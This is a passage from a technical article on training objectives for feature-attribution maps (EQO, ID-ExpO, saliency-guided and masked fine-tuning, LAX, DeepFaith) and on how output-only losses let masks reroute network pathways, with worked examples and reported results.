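| Average (the map) | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.07 | |

The increment from the first mask to the second adds 0.1 to A, 0.7 to B and 0.2 to C. A could gain at most 0.1 because its weight was already 0.9. A patch that enters early is in every later mask, so its average weight across the masks is high, and these averages rank the patches A, B, C, D. If the masks held only zeros and ones, five mask sizes would give at most six different averages, and most of the 50,176 pixels would tie. The fractional values help break those ties.

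Zhang and McMillan describe EQO as optimising the whole insertion curve jointly, but the algorithm finishes each mask before it starts the next. If two patches are convincing only together, the smallest mask may be too small to hold both and include a third patch instead, which then stays in all the larger masks. A map that placed the pair first might have scored higher over the whole curve.

A low training loss also does not guarantee a high insertion score, because the predictor may recognise a patch shown at 30% strength in training, whereas the hard test either shows a patch completely or hides it. Zhang and McMillan train on the soft masks, then separately score the averaged map with the ordinary test.

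### Why EQO trains on the logit

EQO raises the logit, but Zhang and McMillan report the insertion score as a probability, which is the usual definition and allows comparison with other methods. The logit is better for training because its gradient with respect to itself is always 1, while a class's probability p changes with its own logit at a rate of p(1 − p). EQO starts with an empty mask, so the predictor's first input is the bare reference. If the predictor gives equal probability to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes there, p is 0.001 and the softmax shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 1,000. The area penalty does not shrink, and since it pushes all pixels equally, it would outweigh the evidence about which pixels matter.

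Yoshikawa and Iwata avoid the problem differently, by using the logarithm of the probability. Its gradient with respect to the logit is 1 − p, or 0.999 at the same starting point. Unlike the logit, the log probability also takes account of the rival classes. EQO's loss would not account for the husky's pointed ears, which are evidence for "fox", although leaving them out raises the dog probability. The logit's gradient also stays at full strength when p is already 0.99 and the insertion score can rise almost no further. The logit isn't indispensable, since Schinagl and colleagues train on plain probabilities, but their explainer learns from many images and from points all along the curve, while EQO starts from an empty mask each time.

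### How much the choice of mask matters

Zhang and McMillan compared several ways of building the mask on VGG16, an image classifier, using photographs from ImageNet. They tried replacing the nested masks with a single soft mask and an L1 penalty, which adds a fixed amount to the loss for every unit of mask weight and sets no target area.

| What they optimised | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
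| Three nested masks | 0.509 | 0.107 |
| Five nested masks (default) | 0.512 | 0.117 |
| Nine nested masks | 0.532 | 0.125 |
| One mask, L1 weight 0.1 | 0.328 | 0.226 |
| One mask, L1 weight 0.01 | 0.464 | 0.147 |
| One mask, L1 weight 0.001 | 0.213 | 0.102 |
| One mask, no area penalty | 0.127 | 0.156 |

The single mask reached 0.464 at its best weight, compared with 0.512 for the default. A single mask covers only one point on the insertion curve. Pixels with equal weight in the mask have no order, so the ranking within the selected area is partly arbitrary. The L1 weight also controls the size of that area only indirectly, so the same penalty per pixel can produce a large mask for one image and a tiny one for another.

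The gap of 0.048 may overstate the advantage of nesting, because the three weights are a factor of ten apart and an intermediate value might have done better. Longer optimisation probably does not explain the gap, since three nested masks score almost as high as five, and tripling the number of steps at each size raised the default only to 0.518. The table also shows that one score is not enough, because with an L1 weight of 0.001 the single mask has a better deletion score than the default but less than half its insertion score.

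Zhang and McMillan also tried hard masks with a straight-through gradient. The forward pass uses a real mask of zeros and ones, so the predictor receives the same kind of image as in the test. The backward pass ignores the rounding and passes the gradient straight to the scores behind the mask. With the four patches and s = 1, the predictor receives only A, and the gradient estimates the effect of fading in a little of B. But a hard mask includes B either fully or not at all. As B's score rises, the predictor's input stays the same until B's score passes A's, and then B replaces A completely, a swap whose effect the gradient didn't estimate.

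The straight-through masks reached an insertion score of only 0.128. Zhang and McMillan conclude that continuous masks are easier to optimise, and the mechanism supports this. However, a single mask with no area penalty scored almost the same, which suggests that the run broke down, and a more carefully tuned version might do better. Straight-through gradients are commonly used for discrete choices in machine learning, so one failure here is weak evidence against them.

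All of these comparisons, including the default of 0.512, use ClipGrad, a filter that blocks gradient steps that would move inner activations away from their clean values. The figures therefore compare the masks when used with this filter and may not hold for a purely output-based loss. Without the filter, EQO gets a higher insertion score, but does so through pathway rerouting.

### Why optimising deletion failed

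Zhang and McMillan also had EQO optimise the deletion curve directly. The resulting maps scored 0.145 on insertion and 0.489 on deletion, where lower is better. This deletion score was far worse than the default's 0.117. Zhang and McMillan therefore optimise insertion and use deletion only as a check.

The two scores suggest that the deletion-trained maps may rank features in roughly the reverse order. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains that when the test runs through every feature, inserting the most important features first is the same as deleting the least important first. Reversing a map's ranking therefore swaps its insertion and deletion scores. With its ranking reversed, the default map would score about 0.117 on insertion and 0.512 on deletion, close to what the deletion-trained maps scored.

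The weakness of a deletion loss is that destroying a prediction is easier than supporting one. Scattered grey specks may confuse a classifier without removing the evidence it used. But if the optimisation had found only such specks, the ranking would probably have been close to random, and a random ranking has about the same insertion and deletion scores on average. The wide gap between 0.145 and 0.489 means that the maps contained information about which pixels mattered, but ranked them in roughly the wrong order.

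This could happen because EQO's masks mark the pixels to keep. If the loss rewards a low logit from those pixels, the smallest mask keeps the least useful ones, and averaging then gives them the highest scores in the map. This explanation is inferred from the scores, and Zhang and McMillan's result doesn't rule out other faults in the optimisation.

Deletion can work as a training signal when it uses the same ranking as insertion, because a reversed map would then do badly on both. Schinagl and colleagues give the two equal weight in one loss. They tested their explainer on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches), and averaged the scores over black, grey and blurred references. It scored 0.611 on insertion and 0.138 on deletion in a single pass of 0.016 seconds. The best competitor on both scores, TIS, which removes patches from the transformer's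 input, scored 0.638 and 0.142 but took 1.17 seconds. With three extra gradient steps on each test image, the explainer reached 0.649 and 0.122, better than TIS on both, in about half a second.

The advantage was smaller on a second classifier, ViT-B/32. There, the explainer with three extra steps had a much lower deletion score than TIS (0.126 against 0.170), but the two had almost equal insertion scores (0.608 against 0.609).

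The explainer was trained to improve these same scores, so they mainly show that progress on the soft masks carries over to the hard test. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that insertion and deletion are proxies for explanation quality and are sensitive to the choice of reference. They also report gains on measures outside the training loss, including ROAD. But all the losses above depend only on the predictor's output, which leaves them open to pathway rerouting.

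## Should the predictor be trained, or the explainer?

An insertion loss depends on both the predictor's weights and whatever produces the attribution map, so gradient descent can reduce it by changing either. ID-ExpO trains the predictor and keeps the explainer's formula fixed, while the explainer network of Schinagl and colleagues learns to explain a frozen predictor. When the predictor is frozen, a better score means that the map explains the same network better, but when the predictor is trained, the network itself may have become easier to explain.

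### The full objective of ID-ExpO

Yoshikawa and Iwata start from a classifier that has finished its ordinary training and fine-tune it, meaning that they train it a little further, on the loss

L = L_CE + λ₁ L_ins + λ₂ L_del + λ₃ Σ_i φ_i²

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image, which protects accuracy. L_ins and L_del are the logarithmic insertion and deletion losses, computed on softly masked images. The last term is the sum of the map's squared scores φ, and the three λs are weights. Every term uses the correct label, not the one the predictor chose.

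L_CE equals −ln f(x), and L_del contains another −ln f(x), so we can also write the objective as

L = −(1 + λ₂) ln f(x) − λ₁ × average of ln f(inserted) + λ₂ × average of ln f(deleted) + λ₃ Σ_i φ_i²

The loss rewards confidence in the correct label on the clean image and on images that keep the highest-ranked pixels, and penalises it on images with those pixels removed. The deletion term has no lower bound, because ln f(deleted) goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. A large λ₂ could therefore overwhelm the terms that keep the classifier accurate.

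The loss penalizes φ because the insertion and deletion terms push the scores of important and unimportant pixels apart. The soft masks do not depend on the map's overall scale, so those two terms do not stop the scores from growing. Yoshikawa and Iwata were concerned that very large scores would disturb the updates to the predictor.

They also compute both terms over only the top 30% or 50% of pixels. So the order of the remaining pixels doesn't affect the loss, and the predictor must predict from only the part of the image that the map ranks highest.

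### The gradient through LIME and Grad-CAM

The predictor's weights affect L_ins directly, by determining the probability that the network gives to a masked image. They also affect it through the map, which the explainer builds from the network's outputs or activations. The map determines which pixels the mask shows. Backpropagation follows both paths, so the explainer's formula has to be differentiable.

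LIME divides the image into D squares, hides random sets of them in M copies of the image, and runs the predictor on every copy. It then fits a linear model with one coefficient per square:

φ = (ZᵀKZ + εI)⁻¹ ZᵀK p

Z is a table of zeros and ones recording which squares each copy shows, and K gives more weight to copies that are closer to the full image. ε is a small constant that stabilises the fit, and p lists the M probabilities. Yoshikawa and Iwata used 64 squares and 200 copies.

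Suppose there are only two squares, A and B, all copies have equal weight and ε is zero. The predictor gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 when it receives both squares, 0.6 with A alone and 0.3 with B alone. The formula then reduces to

φ_A = (0.9 + 2 × 0.6 − 0.3) / 3 = 0.6
φ_B = (0.9 + 2 × 0.3 − 0.6) / 3 = 0.3

If a change in the weights raises the probability for A alone by 0.01, φ_A rises by 0.0067 and φ_B falls by 0.0033. The multipliers 2/3 and −1/3 come from the masks and do not depend on the network. The gradient of each LIME score is therefore a fixed weighted sum of the gradients of ordinary outputs, so training needs only first derivatives. However, backpropagation has to run through all 200 copies of every training image. KernelSHAP, a related explainer, uses the same formula with a different K.

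Grad-CAM is harder because its formula already contains a gradient. It takes the activation maps A_i of one inner layer, where each map records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position, and weights each map by the average rate at which the class probability changes with it:

φ = max(0, Σ_i ω_i A_i), where ω_i is the average of ∂f/∂A_i over all positions

The method then stretches the result to the size of the image. To find how φ changes with the predictor's weights, we must differentiate ω_i, which is itself a derivative, so training needs second derivatives.

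A network with one activation a and one weight w shows the effect. Let f = σ(w × a), with a = 1 and w = 2. The probability is 0.881 and its slope with respect to a is w × f × (1 − f) = 0.210, which is also the Grad-CAM score. Raising w to 2.1 increases the probability to 0.891 but lowers the score to 0.204, because the sigmoid is flatter there. A method that treated ω as a constant would give w no influence on the score.

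Grad-CAM needs far fewer runs of the predictor than LIME to produce a map, but the insertion and deletion terms add more runs. For the 32 by 32 pixel photographs in CIFAR-10, Yoshikawa and Iwata used an 8 by 8 activation map and restored or removed 16 pixels at a time. Covering the highest-ranked half of the pixels takes 32 steps, so each training image needs 64 masked copies for the two terms.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and STL-10

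Yoshikawa and Iwata fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on STL-10, which has ten classes of 96 by 96 pixel photographs. They compared ID-ExpO with fine-tuning on cross-entropy alone and with two methods they adapted from Plumb and colleagues. ExpO-S penalises the predictor when hiding random squares of the image changes its output, and ExpO-F penalises it for departing from LIME's linear model.

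They then used Grad-CAM to explain 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images before and after fine-tuning, and counted how many maps improved on both insertion and deletion.

| Fine-tuning method | Better on both scores | Worse on both scores |
|---|---|---|
| ID-ExpO | 57.8% | 6.9% |
| ExpO-S | 41.9% | 6.7% |
| ExpO-F | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Cross-entropy only | 34.6% | 11.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning also improved more than a third of the maps on both scores, so ID-ExpO's extra terms added about 23 percentage points. About 42% of the images did not improve on both scores after ID-ExpO training, even though its loss trains for that improvement.

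ID-ExpO had the best average insertion and deletion scores on the CIFAR-10 test set with both LIME and Grad-CAM. When Yoshikawa and Iwata chose training settings that put more emphasis on accuracy, the classifier was about as accurate as after ordinary fine-tuning and still had better scores. The exceptions on the image data were Grad-CAM on STL-10, where ID-ExpO did not beat the other methods, and a loss that covered only the top 30% of pixels, which reduced accuracy. They attribute that drop to overly strong regularisation. ID-ExpO also had the best insertion and deletion scores on six tabular datasets, but accuracy sometimes dropped with KernelSHAP, whose weights can be so small that the calculation becomes unstable.

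Training should improve the quantities in the loss, so they also tested sensitivity-n, which is not in the loss. This test hides n randomly chosen features, adds up their scores in the map and measures how well that total correlates with the fall in the predictor's confidence. They hid four squares at a time. ID-ExpO improved the correlation on both datasets, while ExpO-S and ExpO-F did not. This is reasonable evidence that the maps did not merely overfit the insertion and deletion scores. But sensitivity-n also hides squares of the image, so it can't show whether the network has adapted to hidden squares.

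### Training on masked inputs without a trained map

Other researchers have trained predictors on masked inputs without sending any gradient through an explainer. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, aimed to clean up gradient maps, which score each feature by how fast the output changes with it and often look noisy. At every training step their method does the following:

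1. It computes the gradient of the output with respect to the input features and ranks the features by it.
2. It masks the k lowest-ranked features. For images and time series it puts random values in their place, and for text it repeats the preceding high-ranked word.
3. It lowers the cross-entropy loss plus λ × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)), where x is the clean input and x̃ the masked one. They used λ = 1 throughout.

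The KL term makes the predictor's output on the masked input resemble its output on the clean one. The predictor can achieve this by depending less on the features it already depends on least, which should bring their gradients closer to zero. The ranking only selects features to mask, so the method needs neither a soft mask nor second derivatives. On CIFAR-10, saliency-guided training still took about 155 minutes (124 passes through the data at 75 seconds each), compared with 47 minutes for ordinary training (118 passes at 24 seconds each), and needed twice the memory.

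The results on text were mixed. Ismail and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, on three of the ERASER datasets and scored its gradient maps:

| Dataset and score | Ordinary training | Saliency-guided training | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.056 |
| Film reviews, sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.294 |
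| Fact checking, comprehensiveness | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Fact checking, sufficiency | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Sentence pairs, comprehensiveness | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.058 |
| Sentence pairs, sufficiency | 0.420 | 0.387 | 0.366 |

On film reviews, training improved both scores. On the other two datasets, the maps still had worse sufficiency than randomly chosen words. Ismail and colleagues suggest that the rationales there may be so short that the shortened text itself disturbs the model.

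The new training was also tested on ten synthetic time-series datasets with planted informative features. For a convolutional network with integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages gradients along a path from the reference to the input, the maps' precision exceeded that of random maps by 0.233 before the new training and by 0.291 after it. For a transformer with a related method, Gradient SHAP, the margin shrank from 0.069 to 0.023.

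For images, they ran removal tests only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a black background, because they knew that its black pixels carry no information. The accuracy curves differed depending on whether they replaced the top pixels with black, replaced them with the average pixel value, or retrained after replacement. They concluded that removal tests may be unreliable where nobody knows what an uninformative pixel looks like.

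Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) addressed that problem for text in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa, without using any explanations, so that any set of masked words would be a familiar input. Half the texts in each training batch are left intact. For each of the others, the method draws a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the words at random.

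Across 16 classification datasets, masked fine-tuning did not lower average performance on intact text, although training took about twice as many epochs and was sometimes unstable for the larger RoBERTa on two synthetic tasks. A fully masked text reveals only its length, so a model should do about as well on it as always guessing the most common class. Models with masked fine-tuning matched that baseline, while models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

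Madsen and colleagues also ran a statistical test that compares a model's activations on masked texts with their usual range on validation data. After masked fine-tuning, the test found no unusual activations on texts masked according to an explanation, except in a few cases at 100% masking. Such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that an input is familiar to the model.

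Once the model was prepared, explanations could be scored without retraining it for each one. The test masks the top-ranked words in stages, recomputes the explanation each time, and measures how much faster performance falls than under random masking. A score of 100% means that performance fell at once to the fully masked level. On a sentiment dataset, gradient maps scored 40%, and hiding one word at a time and measuring the effect scored 171%. Scores above 100% are possible because a method that separates evidence for and against the label can push the model towards the opposite answer. A search for the most damaging masking order, which optimises the explanation for the test itself, scored 187%.

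That last method has the advantage of changing the predictor only once, before anyone asks for an explanation, and keeping it fixed while the explanation is optimised. However, Madsen and colleagues could not show directly that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, because their test is not valid for a model that has not been fine-tuned this way.

At the interpretability company Guide Labs, Andreas Madsen and Aya Abdelsalam Ismail later applied the idea to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text. Their paper with colleagues, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), builds the idea into its definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. "Agreement" requires the scores in an explanation to predict the effects of a stated set of interventions, such as masking a word, to within a tolerance. "Validity"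 requires the model's training to have covered those interventions.

Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, learns by restoring words that were randomly replaced with a mask token. Training masks anywhere from none to all of the words, so text with missing words is a normal input for the model. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison covers the whole design, including a component that represents human-readable concepts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

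Training a model on masked inputs makes its outputs on those inputs trustworthy, but it does not guarantee that an explanation will predict them correctly. Steerling-8B scores each input word by how much the output logit changes when that word alone is masked. In the credit example, the short credit history and the high credit use add 4 to the output only in combination, so removing either one lowers it by 4. The two scores add up to a predicted drop of 8 when both factors are removed, but the actual drop is 4.

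### Is it still the same predictor?

The simplest objection to training the predictor is that the explanation then describes a different network. Suppose an explainer wrongly ranks the husky's head above the snow. At the insertion step that shows only the head, the snow classifier has activations of (0, 1, 0, 0) and gives "dog" a probability of 0.212. The insertion loss for that step is −ln 0.212 = 1.55, and its gradient with respect to the weight from pointed ears to "dog" is 0.212 − 1 = −0.788. With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step raises the weight from 0 to about 0.08. If training continues until the weight reaches 2, the head alone produces a dog probability of 0.665, the same as the original network gave the whole photograph.

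The map has not changed at all. It was unfaithful to the old network and is now partly faithful to the new one.

Similar accuracy before and after fine-tuning doesn't resolve the objection. Madsen and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input. The CIFAR-10 counts also show that maps change a good deal even under ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't target explanations.

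The objection no longer holds if the fine-tuned network is the one in use. Madsen and colleagues argue that the network tested should be the one deployed, and they criticise tests such as ROAR for measuring a retrained network instead. A hospital that plans to deploy a new classifier could fine-tune it first, then test and explain the version it actually uses. A lender could not use this approach to justify a loan it refused last year, because the network made that decision before it was fine-tuned.

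### Does fine-tuning only teach tolerance of masks?

Another objection is that ID-ExpO may improve the scores just by making the network better at handling incomplete images. Ordinary networks can handle them badly. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave a ResNet-50 ImageNet photographs with patches blacked out. Its predictions drifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which suggests that it was responding to the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was missing, most of its new predictions had little to do with the image's content.

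This also made the explanations unreliable. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different replacement colours, the maps agreed hardly better than random maps would. They then removed the highest-ranked regions according to the network's own LIME map, a map from an identical network trained separately, a map from a different architecture, and a random map. Removing regions changed the prediction at about the same rate for all four maps. Retraining the ResNet with half the patches removed at random largely removed its sensitivity to missing patches.

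Yoshikawa and Iwata reply that their losses train on masked images, and so reduce the bias much as such retraining does. They add that the bias may improve the scores of the methods they compare against, because a network that is sensitive to masks may change its prediction sharply whichever pixels are added or removed. ID-ExpO still scored better than those methods.

This reply is more convincing for deletion than for insertion. If a network's confidence collapses whenever any square is missing, its deletion score is good under any ranking, but its insertion score is poor. Tolerance of masks should therefore raise both scores, which is better for insertion but worse for deletion. A network that had become equally tolerant of all masks would not be expected to improve on both, so the 57.8% is hard to explain by tolerance alone.

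The comparison with ExpO-S supports this. ExpO-S trains the network to keep its output stable when random squares are missing, which is very close to training for mask tolerance. It improved both scores on 41.9% of images, 7 points more than ordinary fine-tuning, and ID-ExpO gained another 16 points. These gains separate the effect of mask tolerance only approximately, because ExpO-S gives more weight to lightly masked images, while the early steps of insertion hide almost the whole image.

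A network trained with ID-ExpO might still learn to respond to the mask itself, as Jain and colleagues' ResNet evidently could. ID-ExpO trains for high confidence when the top-ranked squares remain and low confidence when they are missing. If most objects are near the centre, the network could learn to lose confidence whenever a grey area covers the centre, whatever it hides. That would improve insertion and deletion without making the map a better guide to how the network treats complete photographs. Scoring the fine-tuned network with a reference not used in training, such as a blurred background, would help to distinguish this effect from a better map, since a response to grey squares should not carry over.

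Some predictors need no retraining to handle missing inputs. A vision transformer, for example, can leave out the missing patches. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, it kept its original predictions even when large parts of the image were missing, and retraining hardly changed its behaviour. Its own LIME maps also beat the other three kinds in the removal test. Researchers can run masking tests on the original weights of a predictor like this.

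### Training an explainer for a frozen predictor

Freezing the predictor makes clear which network the explanation describes, but the predictor then has to process masked images that may be unlike those it was trained on. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) introduces LAX, which trains an adapter, a small network attached to a trained, frozen classifier. The adapter turns the classifier's inner-layer activations for an image into a coarse heatmap with values between 0 and 1. LAX enlarges the heatmap, multiplies the image by it and runs the classifier on the result. Gradients pass back through the classifier to update the adapter.

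They designed it alongside a new metric, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI). MSI splits the image at a heatmap threshold and compares the classifier's accuracy on the pixels above the threshold with its accuracy on those below. It also compares accuracy as the pixels above the threshold are gradually added with accuracy as they are gradually removed, and it subtracts the share of the image above the threshold. In one example, a tight mask and a much larger one had nearly identical insertion and deletion scores, but MSI scores of 0.617 and −0.019.

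Singh and colleagues describe LAX as optimising this metric directly, but its loss is simpler:

L = L_CE(correct label, prediction on the masked image) + λ × entropy of the heatmap

Entropy is low when the heatmap's weight is concentrated on a few pixels. The loss therefore rewards heatmaps that are sufficient and compact. Unlike the metric, the loss doesn't measure what happens when the highlighted pixels are removed, so it doesn't train for necessity.

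That may explain LAX's results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Its insertion score was better than Grad-CAM's (0.739 against 0.637), but its deletion score was much worse (0.581 against 0.384, where lower is better). Singh and colleagues attribute the worse deletion score to images with several informative regions, where removing one leaves the others intact. Both explanations fit the results, and training an adapter with an added deletion term would help to distinguish them. On a simpler set of digits with background noise, LAX did better than Grad-CAM on both insertion (0.917 against 0.744) and deletion (0.142 against 0.250).

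Using the correct label as the target is also a problem for faithfulness. If the frozen classifier mistakes a husky for a fox, the loss trains the adapter to find pixels that would make the classifier answer "dog", although the decision to explain is "fox". The predictor's original answer would be a more suitable target for an explainer. The correct label is less of a problem in ID-ExpO, which aims to change the classifier anyway.

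Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, train a separate explainer that learns partly from existing explanation methods. For each image they run up to 14 of these methods, discard near-duplicate maps, and score the rest on ten faithfulness metrics. Any map that falls below a cut-off on even one metric is dropped. The explainer, a transformer, first learns to imitate the maps that remain. A weight α then shifts gradually from this imitation loss to a loss that tests the explainer's scores against the predictor:

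L = α × L_imitation + (1 − α) × L_correlation

L_correlation is minus the correlation, across many subsets of the features, between the total score that the explainer gives to a subset and the change in the predictor's output when that subset is removed.

The earlier four-patch example, where the predictor's probability was 0.9 on the full image, gives both lists for seven subsets. Removing A lowers the probability by 0.2, removing A and B lowers it by 0.6, removing C and D lowers it by 0.3, and so on. With scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for A to D, the correlation is 0.85. With the same scores in reverse order it is 0.49, so the loss favours the original order. The formula adds up scores without ranking them, so the explainer gets a gradient without a soft mask. The correlation loss treats the predictor's outputs as constants, so it needs no gradients from the predictor. The imitation loss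 still relies on these gradients indirectly, because many of the existing methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, use them to build their maps.

Guo and colleagues also prove that a map with the highest possible correlation for every collection of subsets would be optimal on all ten metrics. Their slides in *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) present this as proof that such a map exists, but the theorem assumes its existence, and some networks have no such map. Suppose a classifier answers "dog" if it detects both ears or both eyes. Removing only the ears or only the eyes leaves the answer unchanged, but removing one ear and one eye destroys it. The ideal map would therefore have to give every ear-and-eye pair a higher total score than the two ears or the two eyes. This is impossible, because two ear-and-eye pairs together contain the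 same four features as the two ears and the two eyes, so their scores must add up to the same sum.

The explainer had the best average rank over the ten metrics, or tied for it, on all 12 combinations of model and dataset, which covered images, text and tables. The margin varied, and on ImageNet with a vision transformer, its average rank was 4.4 compared with 4.9 for the next best method, so other methods often beat it on individual metrics. The ten metrics were also used to choose the training maps, so they are not an independent test.

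Training with only one of the two losses gave worse results than training with both. On retina scans with a vision transformer, the explainer trained on both had an insertion score of 0.944 and a deletion score of 0.356. With imitation alone, the scores were 0.913 and 0.463. With the correlation loss alone, they were 0.763 and 0.830, and Guo and colleagues report that training failed to converge. The explainer seems to get most of its quality from imitating existing methods, with the correlation loss refining what it learns from them.

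Once trained, the explainer took about 3 milliseconds to explain an ImageNet prediction by the vision transformer, compared with 95 for integrated gradients and 121 for LIME. It is this fast because it uses only the input and never runs the predictor. But if someone later fine-tunes the predictor, the explainer will keep producing the same maps, whether or not they are still faithful to it.

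## Why is it not enough to match the output?

A loss that depends only on the output has the same value for every set of inner activations that leads to that output. The problem already appears in a network with two inner units, a and b, and the output

y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the clean input gives a = 1 and b = 0, so that y = 1. A perturbed input that gives a = 0 and b = 1 also produces y = 1. The KL divergence or insertion loss is the same for both, although both units have changed and the MSE between the activations is 1.

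The gradient does not lead back to the original unit either. While a and b are both positive, raising either one increases y at the same rate. If a mask can raise b by revealing fewer pixels than it needs to raise a, gradient descent on an insertion loss will mostly raise b. This simplest form of pathway rerouting occurs whether or not b had any part in the clean prediction.

Larger networks also contain such alternatives. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether explanations of a network's inner workings are unique, reports that several different circuits (parts of a network) could reproduce the same behaviour. Training might never find these alternatives, though, and Zhang and McMillan tested whether it does.

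### Optimising the insertion score alone

Zhang and McMillan ran EQO, their nested-mask method, without the filter that holds activations near their clean values. They call this version Unconstrained EQO. They compared it with eleven existing attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, RISE and integrated gradients, on 3,000 ImageNet photographs for each network:

| Measure | Unconstrained EQO, VGG16 | Existing methods, VGG16 | Unconstrained EQO, ResNet50 | Existing methods, ResNet50 |
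|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.729 | 0.098–0.487 | 0.849 | 0.154–0.566 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.185 | 0.039–0.130 | 0.207 | 0.065–0.149 |
| Activation MSE, final block | 3.619 | 0.573–1.173 | 1.494 | 0.491–0.817 |
| Activation cosine similarity, final block | 0.344 | 0.260–0.640 | 0.592 | 0.485–0.709 |
| ρ (lower is better) | 0.793 | 0.339–0.418 | 0.822 | 0.335–0.457 |

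Unconstrained EQO would be the best method by a wide margin if judged on the insertion score alone. On 500 photographs with VGG16, it beat the filtered version by 0.682 to 0.487 with a plain grey reference and by 0.888 to 0.628 with a blurred one, so the choice of reference does not explain its lead.

The maps were scattered. Zhang and McMillan took the highest-ranked fifth of the pixels in each of 100 maps and measured the share in the largest connected patch. The share averaged 2.4%, compared with 76% for a filtered version. A scattered map could still be right, since a network might respond to fine texture, but it is a reason to look further.

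The deletion score gives some warning on these two networks, because Unconstrained EQO scored worse on it than every existing method. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, Unconstrained EQO had an insertion score of 0.844, against 0.596 for the best existing method. Its deletion score of 0.184 was within the range of the others (0.061 to 0.243), so a researcher who reported both scores would have seen nothing unusual.

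### Inducing a class from a black image

In their most direct check, Zhang and McMillan replace the photograph with a completely black image. The reference is grey, the average colour of the training data, so any mask produces only a pattern of shades between black and grey. They choose a class, for example "limousine", and optimise the mask to explain it. If the network's top prediction is then "limousine", they count the class as induced. They repeat this for every ImageNet class except the one the network already predicts for the black image, which makes 999 trials per network.

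On five convolutional networks, unconstrained EQO induced the requested class in 92.8% (AlexNet), 94.7% (VGG16), 97.1% (ResNet50), 97.9% (GoogLeNet) and 100% (ConvNeXt-Tiny) of trials. On DeiT-Small, it did so in 99.5%. The black image contains no limousine, so the evidence for one must come from the mask's pattern.

Zhang and McMillan credit the idea to *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019). Wagner and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified with great confidence and tried to generate an explanation for the class it rated least likely. With no defence, the optimisation succeeded on every image for all four networks they tried. One photograph of an agama (a lizard) produced an "explanation" that the network classified as a limousine with a probability of 1. When they blocked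 gradients that would push units' activations beyond their values for the original photograph, the success rate fell to between 0% and 0.2%.

Both experiments target a class for which the image contains no evidence. An ordinary explanation concerns the class the network has already chosen, and the image usually contains real evidence for that class. The black-input test therefore shows that the optimisation can create evidence that isn't in the image, but not how much of a particular map it created. Wagner and colleagues thought this risk was greatest when the optimisation starts from an empty mask and adds information, as EQO does.

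### Distance from clean activations

The remaining checks use ordinary photographs. At each step of the insertion test, Zhang and McMillan compare the activations of the network's final feature block with the clean activations, using MSE and cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their magnitudes. They then average the results over the steps.

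On VGG16, Unconstrained EQO had an MSE about three times that of the worst existing method, and on ResNet50 nearly twice that of the worst existing method. Cosine similarity separated the methods less well. Integrated gradients scored lower than Unconstrained EQO on both networks (0.260 against 0.344 on VGG16).

Integrated gradients also had the lowest insertion score, 0.098. Its top-ranked pixels barely restore the prediction, so the activations probably stay far from their clean values because the network has detected very little. In the two-unit network with clean activations (1, 0), a perturbed input that excites neither unit has an MSE of 0.5 and an output of 0, while the rerouted input (0, 1) has an MSE of 1 and the full output. A large distance from the clean activations therefore suggests rerouting only when the output is also high, as it is for Unconstrained EQO.

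### Removing the channels behind the clean prediction

Changed activations might still matter little to the answer, so Zhang and McMillan also test whether the insertion score depends on the features that produced the clean prediction. A channel in a convolutional network is a set of units that respond to the same learned pattern at different positions in the image. The calculation for one photograph has four steps:

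1. Run the network on the clean input and note its top class and that class's probability, p₀.
2. In the last feature block, which has 512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet50, set each channel to zero in turn. Keep the one whose removal lowers the probability most switched off.
3. Repeat with the remaining channels, always on top of those already removed, until the probability is at most half of p₀. The removed channels are the clean-supporting set.
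4. Run the insertion test twice for each attribution map, once with the network intact and once with the clean-supporting set at zero throughout.

The result is

ρ = insertion score with the set removed / insertion score with the network intact

A high ρ means that the map keeps most of its score without the channels behind the clean prediction.

The husky classifier has four units in its last inner layer, and we can treat each as a channel. The clean photograph activates the snow and pointed-ear units, and the dog probability p₀ is 0.665. Zeroing the snow unit lowers this probability to 0.212, and zeroing the pointed-ear unit raises it to 0.787. The other two units are already zero. Since 0.212 is less than half of 0.665, the clean-supporting set contains only the snow unit.

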